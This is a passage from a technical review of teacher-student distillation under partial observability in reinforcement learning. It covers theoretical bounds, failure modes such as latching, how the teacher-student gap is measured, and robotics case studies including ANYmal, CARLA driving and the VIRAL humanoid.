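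Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, reduce this problem to a choice between two doors. On each attempt one door is correct, with equal probability, and the student cannot see which. The left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, and the right door gives 1. The teacher always opens the correct door, so the student learns to open either at random and averages 0.75. Always opening the left door averages 1. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost when the student is trained to match the teacher's actions instead of maximizing reward.

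Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, turned this kind of example into a general negative result. It uses two constants, both between 0 and 1. The first, g, measures how informative the observations are. For any two beliefs b and b′, the observation probabilities they imply must differ by at least g times as much as the beliefs themselves:

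‖P(o | b) − P(o | b′)‖₁ ≥ g ‖b − b′‖₁

At g = 1 the observation determines the state. The camera that is right 80% of the time has g = 0.6. The second constant, e, is the reward for the correct action in one hidden state, when the correct action in the other state earns 1. Cai and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that for every choice of e and g there is a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions in which

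J(best deployable policy) − J(ideal distillate) ≥ (1 − e)(1 − g) / 4

where J is the expected return. The result assumes infinite data. It holds whichever policy collects that data, and for a broad family of imitation losses that includes KL divergence.

In the construction, state 1 always produces observation 1. State 2 produces observation 1 with probability 1 − g and observation 2 otherwise. The starting probabilities are set so that the two states are equally likely after observation 1. The ideal distillate then chooses between the two actions at random and earns an expected reward of (1 + e)/4. Always taking the action for state 1, which has the larger reward, earns 1/2, a difference of (1 − e)/4. Observation 1 occurs with probability at least 1 − g, so the expected loss is at least (1 − g)(1 − e)/4. With g = 0.5 and e = 0.2, that is 0.1 out of a possible 1.

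The bound disappears at g = 1, where there is nothing left to average over, and at e = 1, where both guesses are worth the same, so choosing at random does as well as the best deployable policy. The proposition shows only that such problems exist, so it does not imply a loss on any particular robot. It does rule out a general guarantee that distillation will work given informative observations and enough data. Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee under the stronger condition that the history determines the state exactly.

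### Actions the teacher never needs

The losses described so far come from the student choosing badly among actions that the teacher takes. The student can lose more when its best action is one that the teacher never takes.

In a variant of this task, the hand can also move the camera before reaching. This look lowers the score by 0.05 but reveals the object's side with certainty, so the best deployable policy looks first and scores 0.95. The teacher already sees the object's side, so looking would only lower its score, and it never looks. Averaging policies that never look gives looking a probability of zero, whatever the belief. The ideal distillate therefore still scores 0.68, and taking the most probable action raises that only to 0.80. DAgger does not help, because the teacher still labels every situation the student encounters with "reach".

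Weihs and colleagues built two tasks around this problem. In the first, *1D-Lighthouse*, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it sees only a few cells in each direction. It should pick a direction, keep going until it sees an end, and turn back if the goal is not there. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. When neither end is in view, the teacher's advice, averaged over the two possible goal positions, is half left and half right, so even a perfectly distilled student wanders at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 cells away and the agent sees one cell ahead, wandering takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, compared with 9 for walking steadily in one direction.

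One experiment used a two-dimensional version of the problem and varied how far the teacher could see. Students trained by behavior cloning came close to the best possible performance when they had the same field of view as the teacher, but did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The largest differences in view did not always produce the worst students, so the amount of extra information only roughly predicts how much worse the student does.

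In the other task, *Poisoned Doors*, one door always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code that the agent must find by trial and error. The other doors need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes between attempts. A student that cannot identify the good door should learn the code. But the teacher always opens the good door, so a student that imitates it learns to pick at random among the doors without a code. With four doors in all, this averages −0.67. In Weihs and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the same as an agent that avoids the doors without a code and never finds the code.

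A teacher that sees the full state needs neither to gather information nor to be cautious, so the student may learn neither. The safe door is an example of caution, since it provides no information. In Warrington and colleagues' *Frozen Lake*, an agent crosses a lake with a patch of weak ice that only the teacher can locate. The agent loses 2 points per step, gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling through the ice. The teacher crosses the lake and avoids the patch. The student also learned to cross, but it could not avoid the patch and averaged −26.6, whereas walking around the lake would have scored 4. In their second task, pressing a button reveals where the hazard is. The student went straight for one of the possible goals and averaged −54, whereas pressing the button first would have scored 2.

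These scores show that the imitation loss is only weakly tied to the return. Warrington and colleagues observe that a student is guaranteed to do as well as the teacher only if the divergence between them is exactly zero. If any divergence remains, however small, the student's return can be arbitrarily low. The imitation loss curve during training is therefore of little help in judging whether the remaining divergence is harmless.

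### How much the history leaves open

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide*, give a bound that works in the other direction and limits how much a student can lose. It relies on the *decodability error*, the probability of guessing the hidden state wrongly when making the best guess from the history:

decodability error at step t = E[1 − maxₛ b(s)]

For the hand with one camera frame, this is 0.2. Suppose the total return lies between 0 and 1, and the student plays the teacher's actions averaged over its own estimate b̃ of the belief. Their Lemma 3.1 then states that

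J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 Σₜ (decodability error at step t) + Σₜ E‖b − b̃‖₁

The second sum covers errors in estimating the belief, such as those that arise when the student remembers only a few frames. It is zero for an ideal distillate. In the hand example, the bound is 0.4 and the actual difference is 1.00 − 0.68 = 0.32, so the bound is fairly tight. But the bound can become useless over long tasks. A decodability error of 1% at each of 100 steps gives a bound of 2, more than the whole return. How quickly the decodability error shrinks as observations accumulate depends partly on how much randomness the world adds at each step.

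Decodability error also counts uncertainty that makes no difference to what the teacher does. A student may have no idea whether a mug is blue or green, but if the teacher grasps both the same way, the averaged action is simply the teacher's action. Song and colleagues therefore define the *action-prediction error*, which replaces the belief about the state with the averaged policy:

action-prediction error at step t = E[1 − maxₐ π̄(a | h)]

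They prove that this quantity can replace decodability error in the lemma. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, it is never larger than decodability error and can be much smaller.

Two teachers that perform almost equally well can therefore lose very different amounts in distillation. Suppose a mobile robot approaches a post almost directly ahead, and its camera locates the post to within about a centimetre. One teacher always takes the shorter way round, so it steers 20° left if the post is a millimetre to the right of centre and 20° right if the post is a millimetre to the left. The student cannot tell these cases apart, and under squared error it learns to average the two actions and steer straight into the post. Another teacher passes on the left whenever the post is close to the centre. Its path is slightly longer on some attempts, but its action is the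 same for all the positions the camera confuses, so the student can copy it exactly despite being just as uncertain about where the post is.

For continuous actions, if shifting the hidden state by a distance d changes the teacher's action by at most K × d, then the leftover squared error is at most K² times the variance of the hidden state given the history. Halving K cuts this limit to a quarter. States that sensors can't distinguish are usually physically close together, so a teacher whose actions change gradually tends to take similar actions in the states that the student can't tell apart.

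Song and colleagues tested a simple way to get such a teacher. They trained teachers for a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog while adding random noise to the motor commands, then distilled each teacher in an environment with a fixed noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise had lower action-prediction error than the teacher trained at 0.2, and their students earned more reward, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no motor noise, probably because the student could then work out the state almost completely. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

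### When the student treats its own actions as the teacher's

Behavior cloning can also fail in a way that averaging over the belief does not explain. Every history in the training data contains the teacher's past actions, which are excellent evidence about the hidden state. If the teacher has just reached left, the object is almost certainly on the left. At deployment, the history contains the student's own actions, which do not provide that evidence, but the student responds to them as if they were the teacher's.

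Suppose the hand repeatedly reaches for an object that stays on one side, with a new camera frame before each attempt, and the teacher reaches to the correct side 99 times in 100. The object is on the right, but the first frame wrongly indicates left, making the odds 4 to 1 in favor of left. The student reaches left and finds nothing. It then treats its own reach as if the teacher had made it, which multiplies the odds by 99, to 396 to 1. The next frame correctly indicates right. The odds should now be even, but the student's odds fall only to 99 to 1. It reaches left again, and they rise to 9,801 to 1. Each frame can divide the odds by at most 4, while each reach to the left multiplies them by 99, so the student almost certainly keeps reaching left.

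Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this *latching*, and trace it to a single factor in the belief. Let c be a hidden fact that stays fixed during an attempt, and let s now stand for the part of the state that the student can observe. The belief implied by behavior cloning is

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ π_T(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

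and the correct one is

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The factor π_T belongs in the belief over the hidden state only if the teacher chose the actions. A behavior-cloned student keeps this factor even when it chooses the actions itself, so it averages the teacher's policy over the wrong belief. More data of the same kind only makes it learn that belief more accurately. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the same mistake in sequence models as a "delusion". It proposes treating actions as interventions, so that the model learns about the task only from their effects.

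Swamy and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a game that has five levers, one of them correct for the whole attempt. After each pull, the player gets feedback that is sometimes wrong. They ran two idealized players, each computing one of these two beliefs exactly. The player with the correct belief eventually matched the teacher whenever the feedback carried any information. The other player did so under some settings, but under others it picked a lever at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 steps, so it was right one time in five. A small change in the error rate of the teacher or the feedback was enough to switch between these outcomes. The arithmetic for the hand suggests why. If the teacher reaches to the correct side only 60% of the time, each past action counts as evidence at odds of only 1.5 to 1, which the camera's evidence can outweigh. With a more reliable teacher,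 each past action counts for more, so the student latches more firmly.

DAgger largely avoids the problem. As the student's own attempts come to dominate the data, past actions become no more informative in training than they will be at deployment, and the student learns to discount them. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable, a student that learns to imitate the teacher in situations the student itself reaches can approach the teacher's average score per step. They also showed that with behavior cloning, the harm from early mistakes can persist indefinitely.

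Latching also means that memory can make a student worse. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to hold a target speed that only the teacher knew, while the student received a signal for whether it was currently too fast or too slow. With behavior cloning, giving the student the last five steps of history lowered its score, even though that history should have helped it work out the target. With DAgger, the history did not lower the student's score, and its predictions of the teacher's actions eventually became more accurate than those of a student without history. The same pattern appeared with a four-legged robot whose target speed was revealed to the student partway through each run.

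Repeating past actions can be correct. In the binary-digit task from *PAST*, a student cloned from the teacher's own strings would see only strings of identical digits. It would learn to repeat the first digit, and every string it wrote would be correct.

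## How the gap is measured

The *teacher-student gap* is the teacher's score minus the trained student's score on the same task. A large gap may mean that the student needs another sensor, that imitation is teaching it the wrong behavior, or that its training is unfinished. The best deployable policy and the ideal distillate help to tell these causes apart, because they split the gap into three differences. With J for the expected score:

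```
J(teacher) − J(student)
  =  J(teacher) − J(best deployable policy)            cost of missing information
  +  J(best deployable policy) − J(ideal distillate)   cost of imitating
  +  J(ideal distillate) − J(student)                  training shortfall
```

Take the hand that reaches left or right, and suppose its trained student scores 0.62.

| | Reach only | Option to look first |
|---|---|---|
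| Teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best deployable policy | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ideal distillate | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Trained student | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Cost of missing information | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cost of imitating | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Training shortfall | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The gap is 0.38 in both columns, but the remedies differ. A better camera would help most when the hand can only reach. When the hand can look first, it already has nearly all the information it needs, and most of the loss comes from copying a teacher that never looks. In both cases, training the student to match the ideal distillate would gain only 0.06.

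The training shortfall is negative when a student outscores the ideal distillate. A hand that always follows the camera imitates the teacher's probabilities badly but scores 0.80, so its shortfall is −0.12. Something similar can happen in practice, because developers often train a student to output a distribution and then deploy only its central action, as Yin and colleagues did. The part of the gap due to missing information can also be negative if the teacher is poorly trained, but the part due to imitation can't be, because no policy that uses only the history beats the best deployable one.

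Papers use "imitation gap" for several of these quantities. Here it means the gap from missing information plus the gap from imitating, which total 0.32 in both columns. Hossain and colleagues use "privileged imitation gap" for the part of the KL loss that no update to the student can remove. For the hand, that part is 0.72 bits whether or not it can look first, but the gap from imitating more than doubles when it can.

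All of these scores come from simulation. A fourth term, the *sim-to-real drop*, is the student's score in simulation minus its score on the real system. Adding it gives the full difference in score between the simulated teacher and the deployed robot.

### Estimating the best deployable policy

Researchers rarely know the best deployable policy, because it has to specify an action for every possible history. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a ten-step task has 2,046 observation sequences and therefore 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but Song and colleagues point out that finding a near-optimal policy is still computationally intractable in the worst case, even with access to the simulator's hidden state.

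Small problems can be solved exactly. The hand with one camera frame, for example, has only four deterministic rules: always left, always right, follow the camera, or do the opposite. They score 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20. The corridor and frozen-lake tasks are also small enough to solve exactly, which is why the performance lost by imitating the teacher is so clear in them. These tasks don't show how large that loss is on a robot with cameras.

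For larger problems, the usual substitute is a long reinforcement learning run on the student's own inputs. Its score is only a lower bound on the best deployable score, so using it can overstate the score lost to missing information and understate the score lost to imitation. If the run stalls at 0.75 on the reach-only task, the loss from missing information appears to be 0.25 when it is really 0.20, and the loss from imitation appears to be 0.07 when it is really 0.12. If the hand can look first but the run never finds a policy that does so, the run stops at 0.80 and the estimate misses more than half of the score lost to imitation. Song and colleagues trained such runs to convergence on three simulated walking and running tasks without motor noise, and their DAgger students scored higher, so the reinforcement learning policy was not the best deployable one. A safer reference is the highest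 score that any deployable policy has reached, by any method.

Another option is to repeat the teacher's training with the hidden quantities removed from its inputs. The network still receives compact numbers instead of images, so reinforcement learning is easier and may come closer to the true optimum. But this teacher needs a memory too, because history can reveal some of what was removed, as it did for Kumar and colleagues' walking robot. The designer also has to guess which numbers a camera image determines.

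An optimal teacher's score is an upper bound on the best student's score, since extra information never lowers the best achievable score. Any existing student's score is a lower bound, so the two bounds can be quite informative when that student is good.

### Measures in use

Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp the one it wanted. The arm often blocks its own camera. The teacher receives every object's pose, while the student receives the objects currently in view and a plan that the teacher computed from an unobstructed first image. The gap is the difference between their results on the same 511 simulated scenes, with starts varied by the same random shifts of up to 15 mm in each direction and rotations of up to 10 degrees.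 Because the starts match, neither policy can score higher just by getting easier scenes.

The teacher succeeded in 96.7% of scenes and the student in 90.7%, a gap of 6.0 points. Of this, 3.9 points came from pushing objects out of the workspace and 2.1 from running out of moves. The student is deployable, so the best deployable policy scores at least 90.7%, and missing information lowers success by at most 6.0 points relative to this teacher. The gap also depends on the choice of teacher. A tree-search planner that also received the complete scene succeeded in only 88.1% of scenes, 2.6 points below the student.

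**Ratio to the teacher's score.** The same student reaches 94% of its teacher's score but fails nearly three times as often (9.3% against 3.3%), so the ratio makes the gap look small. Ratios also depend on where the scale's zero is. The hand's student has 62% of its teacher's score, but a random reach already scores 0.50. Measured from that baseline, the student has gained 0.12 of a possible 0.50, or 24%. A plain ratio isn't useful when returns are negative, as with the student's −26.6 on the frozen lake.

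**Action error** is easy to compute, since the teacher can label any simulated situation, but it depends on whose attempts produced the situations. Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained two students with the same architecture, number of labels (26,373) and number of updates. The student trained on situations the teacher reached succeeded in 66.7% of scenes, while the one trained on situations a student reached succeeded in 87.8%. Using more than four times as many labels from the teacher's attempts raised the first student's success rate only to 78.8%. Held-out examples from those attempts would probably not have exposed the problem, because they contain few of the situations in which the weaker student goes wrong.

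Measuring the error in situations the student gets into itself fixes this, but a student with a low error can still often fail the task. Suppose the hand lowers itself for 99 steps, in the same way wherever the object is, and then reaches in one step. The ideal distillate agrees with the teacher on all 99 steps and disagrees on 32% of the reaches, so its error is only 0.32% per step even though it fails 32% of its attempts. A hand that looks before reaching scores 0.95, but its look counts as an error because the teacher would not have looked. That is one error in 101 steps, or about 1%, so choosing between the two by action error would pick the worse policy.

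In the binary-digit task from *PAST*, a more extreme case, the student has exactly zero divergence from the averaged teacher but almost never gets a ten-digit string right.

Researchers can measure the gap by training a network to predict the simulator's state from the student's inputs. Song and colleagues did this for their walking and running tasks and found persistent errors, especially in the first few steps. The history may lack the information, or the network may have failed to extract it. They also compared predictors that received two to five frames with one that received ten. The discrepancy was largest for the simulated dog, yet of the three tasks, this was the one where reinforcement learning came closest to the best score. Their action-prediction error is usually more relevant for judging how much distillation will lose.

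The gap can be measured at different task lengths or memory lengths. Song and colleagues varied the length of an attempt from 50 to 450 steps and divided the return by the length, so that a constant loss per step would give a flat line. The shortfall grew markedly with length for behavior cloning and less for DAgger. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little growth when the student could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that the growth comes more from the mismatch between teacher and student than from a shortage of data.

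When Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed their student's recurrent memory, its success rate fell from 90.7% to 85.8%, mainly because more attempts ran out of moves. A drop like this is good evidence that the history contains useful information. No change would be harder to interpret, since the history may add nothing or the student may not have learned to use it.

**Real-world success** is the result users care about, but it combines every source of loss, and the teacher usually can't run in the real world for comparison. Boyalakuntla and colleagues made the comparison possible by having the arm withdraw whenever the teacher needed a complete view. In 40 trials each, the teacher succeeded 95% of the time and the student 90%. The teacher withdrew the arm 16.8 times per trial and took 192.7 seconds, compared with 67.3 seconds for the student, so many users would prefer the student despite its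 lower success rate.

### What counts as success

In the October 2026 survey, Abuelsamen found that 98 of 113 papers on learned dexterous manipulation state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. For grasping, one paper requires the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another requires half a second. For turning an object in the hand, the permitted error in orientation is 0.4 radians in some papers and 0.1 in another. One method's results are reported under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate for the same attempts differs by nearly 20 percentage points between them.

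The success criterion can change the teacher-student gap as well as the scores. The student trained with squared error aims 4 cm short of the object even when the camera is right, so it scores zero if the fingers have to come within 3 cm, but 0.80 if 5 cm is enough. The teacher scores 1.00 under both rules, so the gap is either 1.00 or 0.20. Comparing gaps from two papers is therefore usually not meaningful, though comparing a teacher and student under the same rule still is.

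### Seeds, checkpoints and small samples

Training starts from random numbers, and changing the *seed* that generates them can produce a different policy. Some of Yin and colleagues' peg-insertion teachers learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which worked in simulation but often failed on the real arm. The researchers trained several teachers and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. Success on this test correlated well with real-world performance.

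Many papers train with only three random seeds, and Abuelsamen recommends reporting the results as a range. If three runs score 60%, 65% and 70%, the standard 95% confidence interval for the average is 65% plus or minus 12 points, which is wide enough to cover many claimed improvements. Testing on more scenes does not narrow the interval much, because the variation is between training runs.

Developers also save a policy at many points during training and choose one of these *checkpoints*. Marangola and colleagues kept the best simulated checkpoint from each of three seeds, ran each five times on the real robot, and reported 20 or 30 trials of the best one. If three policies each succeed half the time, the best of their five-trial success rates averages 68%. Fresh trials remove this upward bias, but the result still describes the best of three runs, and a typical run might do worse. The gap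 is fair only if the teacher and student get the same amount of selection. Boyalakuntla and colleagues chose their checkpoints on 178 scenes separate from the 511 test scenes.

Real trials are few. Of the 89 papers in Abuelsamen's survey with real-robot experiments, 19 never give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each condition, the median is 15 and the most common is 10. The survey recommends the Wilson interval for such rates. For a success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

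[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

One of Marangola and colleagues' policies inserted a peg in 20 of 30 trials, or 67%, for which the formula gives an interval of 49% to 81%. Another policy succeeded in 7 of 30, with an interval of 12% to 41%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. But with 20 trials each, 16 successes give 58% to 92% and 12 give 39% to 78%, which is not enough to show that one policy is better. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 84%. In the real-robot comparison in cluttered scenes, the teacher succeeded 38 times and the student 36, but there were too few trials to establish that the teacher is better.

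Estimating a single success rate to within 10 percentage points takes at most 93 trials, and to within 5 points at most 381. Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both are run from the same starting states. Abuelsamen calculates that telling a policy with a 50% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes 93 trials of each without matched starts and 57 with them, if the two policies' results differ on 30% of starts. Grading partial progress can save more trials. The survey cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have needed 80 pass-or-fail trials.

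### A large gap with unknown causes

OmniReset, Yin and colleagues' study of diverse starting points, has one of the larger reported gaps. They report that their image-based students succeed about 50% of the time in simulation, which matches the results on two of the three tasks.

| | Peg insertion | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based teacher, simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
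| Image-based student, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Teacher-student gap (points) | 39.5 | 50.3 | 5.6 |
| Image-based student, real arm | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Sim-to-real drop (points) | −29.9 | −12.7 | 68.6 |

Nobody has measured the best deployable policy or the ideal distillate for these tasks, so how the gap splits among its causes is unknown. Increasing the number of recorded attempts from 10,000 to 80,000 barely changed success in simulation and helped mainly on the real arm, so more recordings of the same kind would probably not close the simulated gap. But the students learned only from situations the teacher reached, and in Boyalakuntla and colleagues' clutter task that choice alone led to a 21-point drop. A substantial training shortfall is therefore plausible for the peg and the table leg, in addition to any loss from what the cameras could not show.

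The real-arm results rest on 41 trials for the peg, 55 for the leg and 52 for the drawer. Yin and colleagues counted a failure only when a person had to step in, so the robot could drop an object and try again. Their software also opened the gripper if the robot stopped moving for two seconds. This scoring is probably more lenient than the scoring in simulation, which would partly explain why the peg's success rate was higher on the real arm. The robot inserted the peg on the first try in 22% of trials. The 95% interval for the leg's success rate, 43% to 69%, just includes the simulated rate, so the leg's apparent improvement may be chance.

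The drawer task had the smallest teacher-student gap and the largest sim-to-real drop. The policy flips the drawer over before pushing it into the cabinet, and Yin and colleagues found that even small differences in control between the simulated and real arms could make this fail.

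## The view that two-phase distillation is enough

Many engineers would accept a gap between teacher and student as long as the student works well enough to put on a robot. Their argument starts with Chen and colleagues, who separated learning to see from learning to act. When a network learns both at once and crashes, the training signal doesn't show whether the cause was a misjudged distance or a bad decision.

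Training the teacher without images also saves a lot of computation. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulation typically runs at least ten times slower with rendering. The student's supervised learning is usually much more stable than reinforcement learning. Supporters expect memory, varied training scenes and DAgger to make the remaining gap small enough for deployment, and their best evidence is a series of robots that have worked outside the laboratory.

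### Driving with a cheating teacher

Chen and colleagues' teacher received a bird's-eye map with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It output a series of points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller turned those into steering, throttle and brake. The teacher learned from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The team shifted and rotated the map at random during training, so the teacher learned to get back into its lane from positions the autopilot never reached. The student received images from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

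They tested several versions of the student on routes with multiple turns, in a town and weather that were new to it:

| How the image-based student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| From the autopilot directly | 20% |
| From the teacher, on recorded drives | 16% |
| From the teacher, including the student's own drives | 64% |
| From the teacher, on recorded drives, for all four commands at once | 96% |
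| From the teacher, with both additions | 100% |

Splitting the problem in two gained nothing by itself. The improvement came from using the teacher in ways a recording does not allow. The teacher could label any situation the student got into, and it could output a path for each of the four possible commands, including the three the car was not following. The direct version was also at a disadvantage because its training data lacked the disturbed drives that earlier systems of its kind had relied on. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a teacher that can label any situation and command than for separating seeing from acting.

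A harder benchmark, on a later version of the simulator, allows a direct comparison with the teacher. These are the success rates in the new town:

| Traffic | Teacher, familiar weather | Student, familiar weather | Teacher, new weather | Student, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Regular | 95% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| Dense | 46% | 51% | 45% | 39% |

There is no clear gap between student and teacher in familiar weather, but in new weather the student falls about 30 points behind on empty and regular roads. The teacher's scores barely change because its map contains no weather. The student most likely failed to interpret unfamiliar images that still showed the road well enough. The same method had completed every empty-road route in new weather on the simulator's previous version, which had different graphics. Supporters of two-phase distillation would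 consider the gap a training shortfall and fix it with more varied images.

### Walking over rough ground

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, applied the method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and trained the teacher by reinforcement learning instead of from demonstrations. The robot was blind and had only joint sensors and an inertial unit. Its teacher received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside force on the body. The student was a convolutional network that took in the last two seconds of the robot's own measurements. It learned to match both the teacher's actions and the teacher's internal encoding of the terrain, and it trained on situations it had reached itself. Training took about 12 hours for the teacher and 4 for the student on a desktop computer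 with one graphics card.

The team also tried training a student network with 0.4 seconds of memory on reward alone. It never learned to balance and walk, though the same network did learn by distillation. The experiment used a single algorithm on 2020 hardware, so it doesn't settle what direct training can do with faster simulators.

Memory mattered most where the ground changed abruptly and made little difference on plain slopes. Students with longer memories climbed higher steps, mainly because they lifted their hind legs higher after the front legs had met the step. Under a steady sideways push, a student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less than one with only the latest reading. Removing the loss on the terrain code also reduced success on steps.

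To find out what the student had inferred, Lee and colleagues trained a separate decoder to recover the hidden quantities from the student's internal activations. When the robot walked onto a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction dropped as soon as the first foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, which matches the length of the student's memory.

The simulator contained only rigid ground, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that the team had never simulated. Two robots used the controller in four one-hour missions at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest in underground exploration, without failure.

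A blind robot is slow because it has to feel its way. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the student a map of ground heights built from depth cameras or laser scanners. Such maps are often wrong. Snow and shiny floors leave holes in them, tall grass looks like solid ground, and a slipping robot misjudges its position and maps the terrain in the wrong place.

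The team therefore corrupted the map during the student's training. In 60% of attempts the errors were ordinary, in 30% the heights were far off, and in 10% the noise was so large that the map was useless. The student's recurrent memory included a learned gate that controlled how much of the map to use. The student's loss had one term for matching the teacher's action and another for reconstructing the true heights and other hidden quantities.

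The new controller walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice the speed of the blind one. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, whereas the blind controller's success dropped at 20 cm. On a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland, the robot took 78 minutes without falling, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76 minutes for people. It stopped only to have its batteries changed and a detached shoe put back on. At the Subterranean Challenge, four of these robots covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall.

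Miki and colleagues also tested the robot with a misleading map. When it stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, the decoded ground height fell as the foot sank and stayed low after the foot lifted off. With the sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. These tests are good evidence that losing one source of information need not cause a collapse if the student has trained without it.

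In 2024, Lee and colleagues built on this controller for their wheeled-legged robot, which covered 8.3 km in Zurich with few interventions. They stopped it when children were in its path, it could not traverse the planned route, or it lost track of its position.

### VIRAL: a humanoid working from colour images

These walking robots either had no camera or used a height map that other software had prepared. VIRAL's student works from raw colour images, and its task involves hands as well as legs. A Unitree G1 humanoid walks to a table, puts down the object it is holding, picks up another, turns around and repeats the cycle at a second table.

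The teacher received the exact positions of the objects and tables relative to the robot, the forces at the fingertips and the current stage of the task. Xue and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 16 graphics cards. Its outputs were commands to an existing whole-body controller, so it did not have to learn balance. People recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control in simulation, and each training attempt started from a moment in one of them. Without these starting points, the teacher's success rate stalled below 10%, compared with nearly 95% for the full method. The teacher output small changes to the previous command, because a version that output absolute commands never reached a high success rate.

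The student received a 108-by-192-pixel image, the positions and speeds of its joints except those in the fingers, and readings of its tilt and rotation. The team trained it with a squared-error loss on 64 graphics cards, running about 65,000 simulated scenes in parallel. They varied the lighting, materials, image quality, camera position and camera delay. They also matched the simulated fingers to the real ones by replaying the same grasping motion on both. In simulated tests with all the visual variations, a student trained without any of them succeeded only 65% as often as one trained with them all.

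On the real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials (92%) with no training on real data. Two people did the task remotely using the same whole-body controller. An expert with more than 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time and took 21.4 seconds per cycle, slightly longer than the student's 20.2. A novice with about an hour of practice succeeded 73% of the time and was much slower. The 95% interval for the student's success rate is 82% to 96%, so the student was probably less reliable than the expert, though not by much.

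The ablations mostly support the standard recipe. With pure behavior cloning, the loss fell quickly, but the student could not correct its own mistakes and did poorly in a second simulator and on the real robot. Letting the student control half of the scenes made the loss fall more slowly but substantially raised success. Students with a memory consistently outperformed one that used only the current image, and longer memories helped further.

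Teachers trained on one or two graphics cards levelled off far below the required performance, while those trained on 8 to 16 exceeded 90%. Using more cards for the student, up to 64, made its training faster and steadier and slightly raised its final success. The student needed four times as many cards as its teacher, even though simulation without rendering may take little compute per step. In Lee and colleagues' blind walking system, the student took less compute to train than the teacher.

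Xue and colleagues plot the student's success in simulation but don't state a final rate, so the exact teacher-student gap is not available. The nearest comparison is between the teacher's success rate of about 95% in simulation and the student's 92% on the real robot. That difference of about 3 points includes both the teacher-student gap and any change in the student's success between simulation and the real robot. If the student did better on the real robot, the teacher-student gap in simulation would be larger than 3 points. With so few real trials, the true difference between the teacher in simulation and the student on the real robot could be anywhere from about −1 to 13 points.

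The team also thinks simulation alone is unlikely to achieve general-purpose manipulation in the near future. Every new material, household task and reward function takes engineering work, and a few days of good remote-control data can often achieve more on a particular task than months of simulation work. These doubts would apply equally to a policy trained in simulation without a teacher.

### A guarantee when the history determines the state

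There is also theoretical support for distillation. Cai and colleagues, who proved that it can fail even with infinite data, also found a condition under which it provably works. They call it the *deterministic filter condition*. A filter, in this sense, is the rule that updates the belief after each action and observation. The condition requires the first observation to identify the starting state. After that, the previous state, the action and the new observation must together identify the next state:

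sₜ = ψ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here ψ is a fixed function that need not be known in advance. Equivalently, the full history always determines the state, so the belief assigns probability 1 to a single state.

Several kinds of environment meet the condition. In one, the starting state is always the same and each action has only one possible result, so a robot can work out where it is from its own moves, even if its sensors are useless. In another, the world may be random, but each observation can come from only one state. An example is a camera that always shows everything relevant on a table, even if changes in lighting produce many different images of the same arrangement. In a third, a single observation can be ambiguous, but the recent history identifies the state. The docking robot from the background section would qualify if it always started at rest and its distance readings were exact. The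 history needed can be long, and its length can be unknown.

The first of the proof's two steps is to learn a decoder. Developers run the teacher in simulation and record each state, the action taken, the next observation and the state that followed. They then train the decoder to predict the new state from the other three. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the true new state as the label.

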